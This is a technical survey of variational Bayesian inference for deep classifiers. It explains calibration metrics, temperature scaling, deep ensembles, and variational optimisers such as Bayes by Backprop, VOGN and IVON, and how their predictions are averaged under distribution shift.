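# Variational Bayesian inference and the calibration of deep classifiers under distribution shift

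## Calibration, distribution shift and the two standard remedies

Variational Bayesian inference is a method for approximating a probability distribution that is too complicated to compute exactly. In deep learning, it is usually applied to the weights of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary training finds one value for each weight, whereas the variational method fits a distribution over the values that are plausible given the training data. For classifiers, which sort inputs such as images or texts into a fixed set of classes, the main reason to use the variational method is to get better probabilities. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration matters wherever people act on these probabilities, for instance by passing uncertain scans to a radiologist.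 It is hardest to achieve under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from the data it was trained on.

### From logits to overconfidence

The last layer of a classifier with K classes outputs K real numbers, its logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the total:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The softmax function turns logits of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability, here 0.67, is its confidence. Doubling every logit raises the confidence to 0.87 without changing the prediction, because the prediction depends only on which logit is largest, while the confidence depends on the gaps between them.

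The cross-entropy loss for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. It reaches zero only at a probability of exactly 1, which no finite logits produce, so a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by widening the spread of its logits. According to *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration* (Joy, Pinto and colleagues, 2022), the gradient used to update the last layer fades only as the correct logit goes to plus infinity and the others to minus infinity, so training keeps enlarging the weights. Training does not check whether confidence on new data has kept pace with accuracy.

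Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, showed how much a network's confidence can differ from its accuracy. They compared LeNet, a small network from the 1990s, with a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. The residual network was more accurate, but its confidence was far too high. Late in the training of a similar network, test error fell from 29% to 27% while loss on the same test data got worse, which suggested that the network was becoming more accurate by making its probabilities less reliable. Deeper and wider networks had larger calibration errors, and so did networks with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights, though Guo and colleagues did not claim that these factors caused the errors. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered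 Classifier*, think that overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Modern networks can overfit without losing accuracy on new data, and theoretical work on logistic regression shows that calibration does not simply worsen as a model gains parameters.

The 2017 findings are now partly out of date. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that newer and more accurate image models were not generally worse calibrated, and that two designs without convolutions, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the best calibrated. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested three current designs, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. On ordinary test images, all three were underconfident rather than overconfident, meaning that they were right more often than their confidence implied. ConvNeXt classified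 86.2% of the images correctly, with an average gap of 0.094 between confidence and accuracy. A Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a smaller gap of 0.038. Hekler and colleagues did not isolate the cause, but suspect some mixture of architecture, very large pretraining sets and heavy regularisation. When they fine-tuned such models on four medical image collections, the trade-off between accuracy and calibration disappeared.

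Fine-tuning, the further training of an already trained model on a new task, tends to bring overconfidence back. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Early Stopping* that models trained with one pass over a huge dataset are often well calibrated, and that many passes over a small dataset make them overconfident again. For example, the mean confidence of the text classifier in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) exceeded its accuracy by 4.8 points after fine-tuning on 5% of the available examples, and by 6.6 points after fine-tuning on all of them. Whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident therefore needs to be measured for each model, because a method that lowers confidence makes an underconfident classifier's calibration worse.

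### Measuring calibration

Perfect calibration means that among the predictions with confidence p a fraction p is correct, for every p between 0 and 1. No finite test set can check this directly, since hardly any two predictions share exactly the same confidence. The usual substitute sorts the n test predictions into M bins by confidence (Guo and colleagues used fifteen) and compares each bin's accuracy with its average confidence. The expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap, weighted by the size of the bins:

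$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

In an example with 100 predictions in two bins, 60 have a confidence of 0.95, and 51 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.85. The other 40 have a confidence of 0.65, and 28 of them are right, an accuracy of 0.70. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

That number does not show that the sixty were overconfident and the forty underconfident. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, therefore also compute a signed ECE, which uses accuracy minus confidence without taking the absolute value, so a negative result means overconfidence. In the example it is −0.06 + 0.02 = −0.04. The signed error equals the overall accuracy, 0.79, minus the overall mean confidence, 0.83, so it does not depend on the choice of bins. But errors in opposite directions offset each other, and a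 badly calibrated model can score zero. Seligmann and colleagues found this rare because most models err in the same direction on nearly all their predictions, but they report both numbers anyway. For two-class problems, *V-ECE* (2026) splits the error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part that add up to the whole error. For the 100 predictions, the parts are 0.06 and 0.02.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, point out that ECE also depends on the binning scheme, becomes unreliable on small test sets, and covers only the probability of the predicted class. A more basic problem is that a useless model can get a perfect score. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, give the standard example of a model that ignores its input and always outputs the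 class frequencies. With two equally common classes, it always assigns 0.5 to each and is right half the time, so its ECE is zero even though its predictions carry no information about individual inputs.

Proper scoring rules close this loophole. Such a rule scores a predicted distribution against the label that occurred, and its expected value is best when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Two are in common use, and for both of them lower is better. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is the cross-entropy loss computed on test data: minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and a vector with 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere,

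$$\text{Brier} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} (p_k - t_k)^2$$

which runs from 0 to 2. Some authors, Ovadia and colleagues among them, write the formula with a division by K, so scores from different papers are not always on the same scale. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the NLL is 0.41 and the Brier score 0.18 if the first class is correct. If the third is correct they are 2.41 and 1.33. The NLL has no upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can dominate it, and Ovadia and colleagues warn that it can over-emphasise very small probabilities. They fault the Brier score for the opposite, its insensitivity to rare events.

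Suppose the 100 predictions came from a problem with two equally common classes. Their average NLL is 0.54 and their Brier score is 0.335. The model that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.69 and 0.50, which is worse on both, even though its ECE is lower.

Berta and colleagues explain such reversals by splitting every proper score into calibration error, which an ideal correction of the outputs would remove, and refinement error, which remains afterwards and measures how well the outputs separate the classes. Of the Brier score of 0.335, only 0.014 is calibration error and 0.321 is refinement error; the constant model has a calibration error of 0 and a refinement error of 0.50. Correcting finished outputs can reduce calibration error but not refinement error. Averaging several networks changes the predictions themselves and may reduce both, so a lower NLL from averaging is not in itself evidence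 of better calibration.

### Three kinds of unfamiliar data

Experiments on distribution shift use three kinds of data, one of which is corrupted inputs. These are ordinary test images that a program has degraded with noise, blur, artificial fog or heavy compression. Ovadia and colleagues applied 16 distortions at five strengths each, producing 80 shifted versions of a single test set. Corruption is convenient to study because the labels remain valid and the experimenter controls the severity.

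Natural shift arises when data come from another place, time, population or instrument. The eight tasks of Roschewitz and colleagues include mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides stained with a different protocol, and wildlife photographs from new locations. In four of the eight tasks, class frequencies change along with the images. Roschewitz and colleagues chose such data because findings on synthetic corruption do not always hold on realistic shifts, and most earlier work on calibration under shift had used only corrupted images.

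In both cases the correct label is still one of the model's classes, so the model can stay calibrated even if its accuracy falls. If blur cuts accuracy from 90% to 60%, a calibrated model's average confidence also drops to 60%, and a user can see that something has gone wrong.

A network trained to read handwritten digits must assign some digit to a picture of a letter. No label is correct for such an input, so accuracy, ECE, NLL and the Brier score are undefined. Researchers look instead at the entropy of the output, which is minus the sum of each probability times its logarithm. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K classes are equally likely. A model should have high entropy on unknown classes, but it can do so and still be poorly calibrated on blurred images of the classes it was trained on.

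### Temperature scaling

The remedy for miscalibration that needs the least computation is to divide every logit by one positive number T, the softmax temperature, before applying the softmax. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. For the logits 2, 1 and 0, raising T from 1 to 2 lowers the confidence from 0.67 to 0.51 and raises the entropy from 0.83 to 1.02. The predicted class stays the same because dividing by a positive number preserves the order of the logits. Mattei and Loureiro prove that the entropy increases with T in general, and that no other linear transformation of the logits leaves every predicted class unchanged.

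Fitting T requires labelled validation examples that the network did not train on. The weights stay frozen, and a simple search finds the T with the lowest average NLL on those examples. Mattei and Loureiro show that this is a convex problem in 1/T with a single solution, provided the network gets at least one validation example wrong. If it gets all of them right, the best T is zero, which makes every prediction completely certain. This can happen because the validation set is too small, and fitting T then makes overconfidence worse. According to Mattei and Loureiro, minimising NLL can correct the overconfidence it produced in training because a single parameter fitted to fresh data has little room to overfit.

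Guo and colleagues found that, on unshifted test data, temperature scaling cut the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%, and that of a 152-layer network on ImageNet from 5.5% to 1.9%. A more flexible correction, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and so has about 10,000 parameters to fit on CIFAR-100, overfitted the validation data and raised the 110-layer network's ECE to 25.5%. Temperature scaling also works on underconfident models, with a T below 1. Hekler and colleagues used it to reduce ConvNeXt's ECE from 9.4% to 1.6%.

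A single temperature cannot adjust some predictions differently from others. If the 100 predictions of the earlier example serve as the validation set, the NLL is lowest at T = 1.59. This temperature lowers the confidence of the sixty confident predictions from 0.95 to 0.86, close to their accuracy of 0.85. It also lowers the confidence of the other forty, which were already underconfident, from 0.65 to 0.60, further from their accuracy of 0.70. The overall result is still better, with the NLL falling from 0.54 to 0.51 and the ECE from 0.08 to 0.05, while the signed error changes from −0.04 to +0.03. Joy and colleagues make the same criticism for real networks, where the fitted temperature is usually above 1 and lowers the confidence of right and wrong predictions alike. T also stays fixed when the data change, although the best temperature depends on the share of wrong predictions, as Zou,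 Deng and Zheng (2023) show in *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift*.

### Deep ensembles

A deep ensemble uses extra computation to get predictions that do respond to the input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train M copies of the same network and average their predicted probabilities. Each copy trains on the whole training set, but starts from its own random weights and sees the examples in its own random order. The random starts alone make the members differ enough. Giving each member its own random resample of the data, a common technique with other kinds of model, made results worse because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

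Averaging can lower an ensemble's confidence when its members disagree. If one member gives a class a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.3, the ensemble gives it 0.6. If the members agree, averaging changes nothing. The ensemble's confidence on an input can never exceed the average confidence of its members. This helps when the members are overconfident, but it also means that members that are well calibrated on their own can combine into an underconfident ensemble. Roschewitz and colleagues cite earlier work in which ensembles were no better calibrated than their members, though in their own experiments the ensembles were better calibrated.

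The gains in accuracy are easier to see. On ImageNet, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues measured a top-1 error (the share of images misclassified) of 22.2% and an NLL of 0.959 for a single network. Five networks together reached 19.1% and 0.809, and ten reached 18.7% and 0.789. They recommend five as the default. Ovadia and colleagues tested up to 50 networks on CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of small photographs, and also found that five gave most of the benefit.

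An ensemble of M networks needs M times the training, M times the memory and M times the computation for every prediction. The members can train and run in parallel, so the waiting time need not grow, but the total computation still does. Five copies of a small image classifier are easy to train and run, but five copies of a large pretrained model may be infeasible.

The Bayesian approach learns one probability distribution over the weights, favouring weights that fit the training data and the prior assumptions, and averages the predictions of networks drawn from it. Seligmann and colleagues describe the hope that networks that all explain the training data will disagree about inputs unlike it, making the averaged prediction less confident on those inputs.

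## Learning a distribution over the weights

Bayes' theorem defines the distribution that the Bayesian approach needs. Let w stand for all the weights of a network, D for the training data, and p(w) for the prior, a distribution that the modeller chooses before training, usually to favour small weights. The weight posterior, the distribution over weights given the prior and the training data, is

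$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)},\qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The likelihood p(D | w) is the joint probability that a network with weights w assigns to the correct training labels. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss summed over the training examples.

Computing the numerator for one setting of the weights takes a single pass through the training data. The denominator p(D) is the sum of the numerator over every possible setting, which is infeasible to compute for a deep network. ResNet-20, a small image classifier, has about 272,000 weights, so a grid with only ten values per weight would need 10 to the power of 272,000 passes. Some simple models have a formula for the sum. In linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior, for example, the numerator is a Gaussian function of w, and its integral has a known formula. Khan, Nielsen and colleagues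 (2018) explain in *Fast and Scalable Bayesian Deep Learning by Weight-Perturbation in Adam* that the likelihood and prior of a deep network do not share a common form, so the integral of their product has no such formula. Some sampling methods draw weights from the exact posterior without computing the integral, but Seligmann and colleagues consider that they require too much computation for most deep networks.

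### The variational objective

Variational inference looks for a simpler distribution q(w), the variational posterior, that is as close as possible to the weight posterior. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log q(w) − log p(w | D) over weights drawn from q. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. This formula contains the posterior, which nobody can compute, but substituting Bayes' theorem for it gives

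$$\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w\mid D)\bigr)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{q}\bigl[-\log p(D\mid w)\bigr]+\mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\bigr)}_{F(q)}+\log p(D)$$

The intractable integral now appears only in the last term, which is the same for every q. Minimising F(q) therefore minimises the divergence between q and the posterior, and computing F(q) requires only the training loss and the prior. Since this divergence cannot be negative, −F(q) is never larger than the log evidence, log p(D), so it is called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO.

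F(q) has two parts. The first is the expected training loss, which is the average cross-entropy of networks drawn from q. The second is a penalty for moving q away from the prior, measured by KL divergence. If q could be any distribution, the q that minimizes F(q) would be the exact posterior. *Information Geometry of Variational Bayes* (Khan, 2025) traces this result to work by Arnold Zellner in 1988. The approximation comes from restricting q to a family of distributions that a computer can handle.

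The usual choice is a mean-field Gaussian, which treats the weights as independent and gives each one a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. For ResNet-20, that means learning 544,000 parameters. A Gaussian that also included the covariance between every pair of weights would need about 37 billion.

For a mean-field Gaussian and a Gaussian prior with mean zero and standard deviation σ₀, the KL penalty is a sum over the weights, and one weight contributes

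$$\ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma}+\frac{\mu^2+\sigma^2-\sigma_0^2}{2\sigma_0^2}$$

For a weight with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, and a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the logarithm is ln 10 = 2.30 and the fraction is (0.25 + 0.01 − 1)/2 = −0.37, so the penalty is 1.93 nats (a nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). Most of this penalty comes from the weight's small standard deviation. With the same standard deviation and a mean of 0, the penalty would still be 1.81 nats. Keeping the mean at 0.5 and narrowing the standard deviation to 0.01 would raise it to 4.23 nats. The penalty is zero when the weight's distribution matches the prior.

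*Practical Variational Inference for Neural Networks* (Graves, 2011) interprets the KL penalty and the expected training loss as the expected lengths of two parts of a message. The message transmits the training labels to someone who already has the inputs. The first part describes a network's weights, and the second corrects the network's mistakes. A network that merely memorises its training labels needs precise weights, which make the first part long. In Graves's experiment on speech recognition, a recurrent network with 139,536 weights got 27.1% of speech sounds wrong after ordinary training and 23.8% when it learned a mean and a variance for every weight. The variational network could also train on all the data, because it did not need a validation set to decide when to stop.

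The two parts of F(q) settle the width of each weight's distribution between them. Differentiating F(q) with respect to σ² and setting the result to zero gives

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}=\frac{1}{\sigma_0^2}+\mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial w^2}\right]$$

where L is the total training loss. The second derivative is the loss's curvature, which is large if a small change in the weight makes the loss much worse. Such a weight gets a narrow distribution, and a weight that the loss hardly depends on keeps nearly the full width of its prior. In the example, a standard deviation of 0.1 means that 1/σ² is 100, so the prior supplies 1 and the curvature must be 99.

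### Bayes by Backprop

Minimising F(q) requires its gradient, but the expected loss is an average over infinitely many networks. The loss of a single network drawn from q can serve as an estimate, but backpropagation cannot differentiate through a random draw. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) solves this with an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. It uses reparameterisation, which writes each random weight as a fixed function of its mean, its standard deviation and separate noise, so that backpropagation can compute gradients for the mean and standard deviation.

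1. For every weight, draw a number ε from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and set w = μ + σε.
2. Run the training examples through the network with these weights, and use ordinary backpropagation to find the gradient g of the loss with respect to w.
3. Work out the gradients of F for the two parameters. Raising μ by a small amount raises w by the same amount, and raising σ raises w by ε times as much. With the derivatives of the KL penalty added, the gradient is g + μ/σ₀² for the mean and gε + σ/σ₀² − 1/σ for the standard deviation.
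4. Move both parameters a small step against their gradients.

A large step could make σ negative, so the algorithm stores an unrestricted number ρ and computes σ = log(1 + e^ρ), which is always positive. Each weight now has two parameters instead of one. The only computation that takes much time is the gradient g, which ordinary training also computes.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the KL penalty from the same sampled weights as the loss, instead of using the formula given above. This worked neither better nor worse, but it allowed priors for which no formula exists. Their best results came from a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, so that many weights stay close to zero and a few can grow large. Adjusting the prior during training made the results worse. Because the prior has few parameters, it quickly fitted the poor weights of early training and then made it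 harder for the network to move away from them.

In practice, each step uses a minibatch, a small random part of the training set. With M minibatches, the loss for each should include 1/M of the KL penalty, so that a full pass through the data counts the penalty once. Blundell and colleagues preferred to put more of the penalty on the early minibatches in each pass, with about half on the first, a quarter on the second, and so on.

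### Noisy gradients and Flipout

The gradient estimates in Bayes by Backprop are correct on average, but any single one can be far off. Suppose that the example weight already has its best mean, 0.5, and standard deviation, 0.1, and that the loss around it is a parabola with curvature 99. The true gradients are then zero, but a draw of ε = 1.2 gives a gradient of 11.9 for the mean and 3.8 for the standard deviation, and a draw of −0.3 gives −3.0 and −8.9. A training step usually uses only one draw, so the parameters keep moving even when they are at their best values. The random choice of minibatch adds further noise.

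In ordinary training, a larger minibatch reduces gradient noise because errors on different examples cancel. In Bayes by Backprop this works only up to a point, because all the examples in a minibatch normally share one draw of the weights and therefore share its error. Giving each example its own draw would mean generating and storing a full copy of the weights per example. The local reparameterisation trick avoids the copies by adding the noise to a layer's outputs, which are far fewer than its weights. It is exact only for fully connected layers, so it does not cover the convolutional layers of most image classifiers.

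Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, found a cheaper way to give the examples different weights. Their method draws one matrix of perturbations ΔW for each layer, as before, and then flips the signs of its entries differently for each example n:

$$\Delta W_n=\Delta W\circ r_n s_n^{\top}$$

Here r and s are random vectors of +1s and −1s, and ∘ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. Because the Gaussian noise is symmetric around zero and independent across weights, flipping its signs doesn't change its distribution. Each example therefore gets a valid draw from q, and the gradient stays correct on average. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights but needs only 2,000 random signs per example. Each layer requires two matrix multiplications instead of the one needed for a shared draw, so a training step takes about twice as much computation.

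Wen and colleagues also worked out how much noise this removes. For a minibatch of B examples with a shared draw, the variance of a gradient is

$$\frac{v}{B}+\frac{B-1}{B}\,(c+c')$$

where v is the variance for a single example and c and c′ measure how strongly the shared draw makes the examples err together. Flipout eliminates c and leaves c′, which was too small to matter in any network they tried. If v is 1, c is 0.01 and c′ is negligible, going from 100 examples to 10,000 roughly halves the variance with a shared draw, from 0.020 to 0.010. With Flipout it falls a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 0.0001.

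Reducing the noise does not by itself make Bayes by Backprop practical for large networks. In *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles*, Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues (2019) used it to train LeNet-5, a small network, on CIFAR-10. After 800 passes through the data, the network classified 64.6% of the validation images correctly, compared with 67.7% after 210 passes with the standard optimiser Adam. They could not train any of their larger networks with Bayes by Backprop.

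### Natural gradients

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't account for how much a change in parameters alters the distribution. Moving the mean of a Gaussian by 0.1 hardly changes the distribution if its standard deviation is 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.005 nats between the old and new distributions. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the same move produces a divergence of 50 nats, because the two distributions barely overlap. The natural gradient corrects for this by multiplying the ordinary gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast a distribution changes with its parameters. For the mean of a Gaussian, this amounts to multiplying by the variance σ², so uncertain weights take longer steps than precisely known ones.

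Khan argues that this geometry applies to every variational method. The equation that the best q must satisfy contains the natural gradient, so any method that finds the best q solves that equation, and methods that ignore the geometry should converge more slowly. In linear regression, where the exact posterior is Gaussian, a single full-sized natural-gradient step reaches it from any starting point.

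Applying the natural gradient to a mean-field Gaussian, as Khan and colleagues did in 2018, gives updates that resemble those of Adam. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its squared gradient, and divides its steps by the square root of the second. The variational updates, without momentum, are

$$\mu\leftarrow\mu-\alpha\,\frac{\hat g+\delta\mu}{h+\delta},\qquad h\leftarrow(1-r)\,h+r\,\hat h,\qquad \sigma^2=\frac{1}{N(h+\delta)}$$

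In these updates, α is the learning rate, N is the number of training examples, and ĝ is the gradient of the average loss per example, taken at weights drawn from q. The running average h tracks the curvature of that loss, ĥ is the latest curvature estimate, and r is a small number that sets how fast h changes. The prior contributes δ = 1/(Nσ₀²), which acts as weight decay. For the example weight, with N = 50,000 and a prior of standard deviation 1, h settles at 0.00198 and δ is 0.00002. The variance is then 1/(50,000 × (0.00198 + 0.00002)) = 0.01, which gives the standard deviation of 0.1 from before.

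Using one vector h to set both the step size and the variance saves memory. Bayes by Backprop trained with Adam stores six numbers per weight: the mean, ρ, and two running averages for each. The natural-gradient updates with momentum store three, the same as Adam on an ordinary network.

The method's weak point is the curvature estimate ĥ. The true curvature takes a lot of computation, and it can be negative because the loss of a deep network is not convex. Negative curvature can make the variance negative, and the method then breaks down. Khan and colleagues proposed replacing the curvature with squared gradients, which cannot be negative. Vadam, the version that needs the least computation, squares the average gradient of the minibatch, as Adam does. This lets opposite gradients cancel, so if one example has a gradient of +1 and another has −1, the result is 0. VOGN (variational online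 Gauss–Newton) avoids this by averaging the squared gradients, which gives 1 in the same example.

Osawa and colleagues scaled VOGN up to ImageNet. Because VOGN resembles Adam, they could use standard deep learning techniques such as momentum, batch normalisation, learning-rate schedules and distributed training, in their case across 128 processors. They began training with a KL penalty at a tenth of its full weight and raised it gradually. They trained on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, and setting N to the number of original images gave slightly worse results. They therefore multiplied N by 10 for CIFAR-10 and by 5 for ImageNet, although they could not explain theoretically why this helped. With these adjustments, VOGN reached accuracies similar to Adam's in about the same number of passes through the data.

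However, each pass took longer with VOGN, because deep-learning software is built to return the gradient of a whole minibatch, and squaring the gradients of individual examples takes extra work. VOGN ran two to five times slower than Adam. For an 18-layer residual network on ImageNet, one pass took 76 seconds with VOGN and 44 with Adam.

### IVON step by step

Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, removed most of this overhead with IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). Before training, IVON sets the means μ to the usual random starting weights and the curvature h to a constant h₀. It replaces N in the variance with a setting λ, normally equal to N. Each training step then does the following.

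1. **Perturb the weights.** Draw w = μ + σε, as in Bayes by Backprop, and compute the minibatch gradient ĝ of the average loss at w. Adam computes it at the current weights.
2. **Estimate the curvature.** Multiply the gradient by the perturbation and divide by the variance: ĥ = ĝ(w − μ)/σ².
3. **Average the gradient.** Update g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ, which is the same momentum as Adam's. Dividing g by 1 − β₁ᵗ at step t corrects for its start at zero.
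4. **Average the curvature.** Update h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)²/(h + δ). The last term keeps the variance positive.
5. **Move the mean.** Update μ ← μ − α(g + δμ)/(h + δ), using the corrected g. Adam would divide by a square root here.
6. **Reset the standard deviation.** Set σ = 1/√(λ(h + δ)).

The second step estimates the curvature from an ordinary gradient, without second derivatives or gradients of individual examples. Near the mean μ, the gradient at w is roughly the gradient at μ plus the curvature times the perturbation. Multiplying this by the perturbation and dividing by σ² gives two terms. The term with the gradient at μ averages to zero, because positive and negative perturbations are equally likely. The other averages to the curvature, because the average squared perturbation is σ².

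A single estimate is very noisy. For the example weight, whose true curvature is 0.00198, drawing ε = 1.2 gives an estimate of 0.0027, and drawing ε = −0.3 gives 0.0002. IVON therefore averages the estimates over many training steps. Shen and colleagues typically set β₂ to 0.99999, so h reflects roughly the last 100,000 steps.

Unlike a squared gradient, an estimate of this kind can be negative. The remedy in step 4 comes from Lin, Schmidt and Khan (2020), in *Handling the Positive-Definite Constraint in the Bayesian Learning Rule*, who derived it by following the curved geometry of the set of valid variances. Ordinary algebra is enough to see why it works. With r = 1 − β₂, the update in step 4 is the same as

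$$(h+\delta)_{\text{new}}=\frac{h+\delta}{2}\left[1+\left(1+\frac{r(\hat h-h)}{h+\delta}\right)^{2}\right]$$

The square cannot be negative, so h + δ never falls below half its previous value and the variance can at most double in one step. Suppose h + δ is 0.5, r is 0.1 and the new estimate is 10 below h. The extra term keeps h + δ at 0.5, whereas without it h + δ would become −0.5. With the small r used in normal training, the term is negligible unless the estimate is extreme.

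Shen and colleagues compared the three ways of estimating curvature inside the same optimiser, training ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Expected calibration error was 0.070 when they squared the minibatch gradient, 0.008 when they squared the gradients of individual examples, and 0.009 with IVON's estimate. The per-example version needed 645 megabytes of memory and the other two needed 363, so IVON was about as well calibrated as the per-example version with little more than half the memory.

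They also measured the time and memory of whole training runs against AdamW, the common variant of Adam, for an image classifier and for two sizes of the language model GPT-2:

| Training run | AdamW | IVON | VOGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 | 0.38 hours, 1.7 GB | 0.38 hours, 1.7 GB | 0.68 hours, 2.0 GB |
| GPT-2, 125 million weights | 15.0 hours, 21.8 GB | 18.5 hours, 23.2 GB | not measured |
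| GPT-2, 355 million weights | 37.5 hours, 23.7 GB | 44.7 hours, 27.7 GB | not measured |

Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to Adam's. This holds for their image classifier, but their language models took 19% to 23% longer to train with IVON and used 6% to 17% more memory. They suspect that this overhead comes from drawing random weights and from an implementation they had not fully optimised. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) also attributes most of IVON's small overhead to the implementation of sampling, and *Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (2026) reports a sampling overhead of only about 1%. These figures cover training with one draw per step. Using several draws makes training steadier, but each draw needs its own forward and backward pass.

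IVON has settings that Adam lacks, chiefly λ and h₀, and poor values can make training fail. With h₀ at 0.001, ResNet-20 never exceeded chance accuracy. In *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a rival method, IVON diverged on 14 of 20 random seeds with a network of 83 weights, even with settings chosen by exhaustive search. Shen and colleagues also found that IVON works poorly with batch normalisation, which many image classifiers use, and they used a different kind of normalisation in their ImageNet network.

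### How weight noise changes the mean network

The random perturbations steer training towards flat regions, where the loss stays low over a neighbourhood, because weights that keep the loss low only at one exact setting do badly when noise moves them. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, studied this effect through the loss's sharpness, its largest curvature in any direction. When ordinary gradient descent trains a deep network, sharpness tends to rise until it hovers around 2 divided by the learning rate. Ghosh and colleagues proved that, for a quadratic loss and a Gaussian of fixed variance, the corresponding limit is lower for variational learning. It falls further as the variance grows or as the number of draws per step shrinks.

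The result is a hypothesis for real networks. It was tested on CIFAR-10 with a fully connected network, ResNet-20 and a Vision Transformer. For all three networks, the variational method found flatter solutions than gradient descent and had higher test accuracy. The results were similar when the variances were also learned.

This complicates the comparison with ordinary training. The mean network, which sets every weight to its posterior mean, is not the network that Adam would have found, and it may have better accuracy or calibration even before any averaging. Shen and colleagues therefore report results for IVON's mean network separately from results that average the predictions of 64 sampled networks, since only the difference between the two shows what averaging adds.

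### Related methods

Several other methods also produce a distribution over weights, but of those described here, only rank-1 variational inference minimises F(q). It keeps one ordinary weight matrix per layer and learns distributions only for two vectors, whose product rescales the matrix entry by entry, so it adds few parameters. Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG (stochastic weight averaging–Gaussian) and the Laplace approximation minimise the ordinary training loss instead, as Shen and colleagues point out, although all three have variational interpretations. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units during both training and prediction, and averages the predictions from several random passes. SWAG saves the weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian to the saved copies. The Laplace approximation centres a Gaussian on the weights of a trained network, with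 a width set by the curvature of the loss there. To save computation, users often apply it to the last layer alone.

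## From a distribution over weights to predictive entropy

Variational training ends with a mean and a standard deviation for every weight. To classify a new input x, the Bayesian approach averages the predictions of all possible networks, giving more weight to the more probable ones:

$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw\;\approx\;\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}p(y\mid x,w_s),\qquad w_s\sim q(w)$$

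This can be computed approximately by replacing the weight posterior with the variational posterior q and the integral with an average over S networks drawn from q. Each network makes an ordinary forward pass and outputs softmax probabilities. Averaging these probabilities, which is called model averaging, gives the classifier's final output, and the entropy of that output is the predictive entropy.

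### Model averaging and the mean network

The mean network, which sets every weight to its posterior mean, is faster than model averaging because it needs one forward pass instead of S. But it discards the variances learned in training, as Wieczorek, de Andrade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning*.

Averaging the sampled networks' probabilities gives a different result from using the mean network because the softmax is not linear. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−a), where a is the difference between the two logits and is itself usually called the logit. Suppose that four sampled networks give the first class probabilities of 0.99, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.15 for an unfamiliar input. Their average is 0.61. The corresponding logits are 4.60, 2.20, −0.41 and −1.73, which average 1.16. If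 only the last layer's weights are random, the logit is a linear function of them, so a network with the average of the four sets of weights has a logit of 1.16 and gives the first class a probability of 0.76. The first network's logit of 4.60 raises the average logit a great deal, but its probability cannot exceed 1, so it raises the average probability much less.

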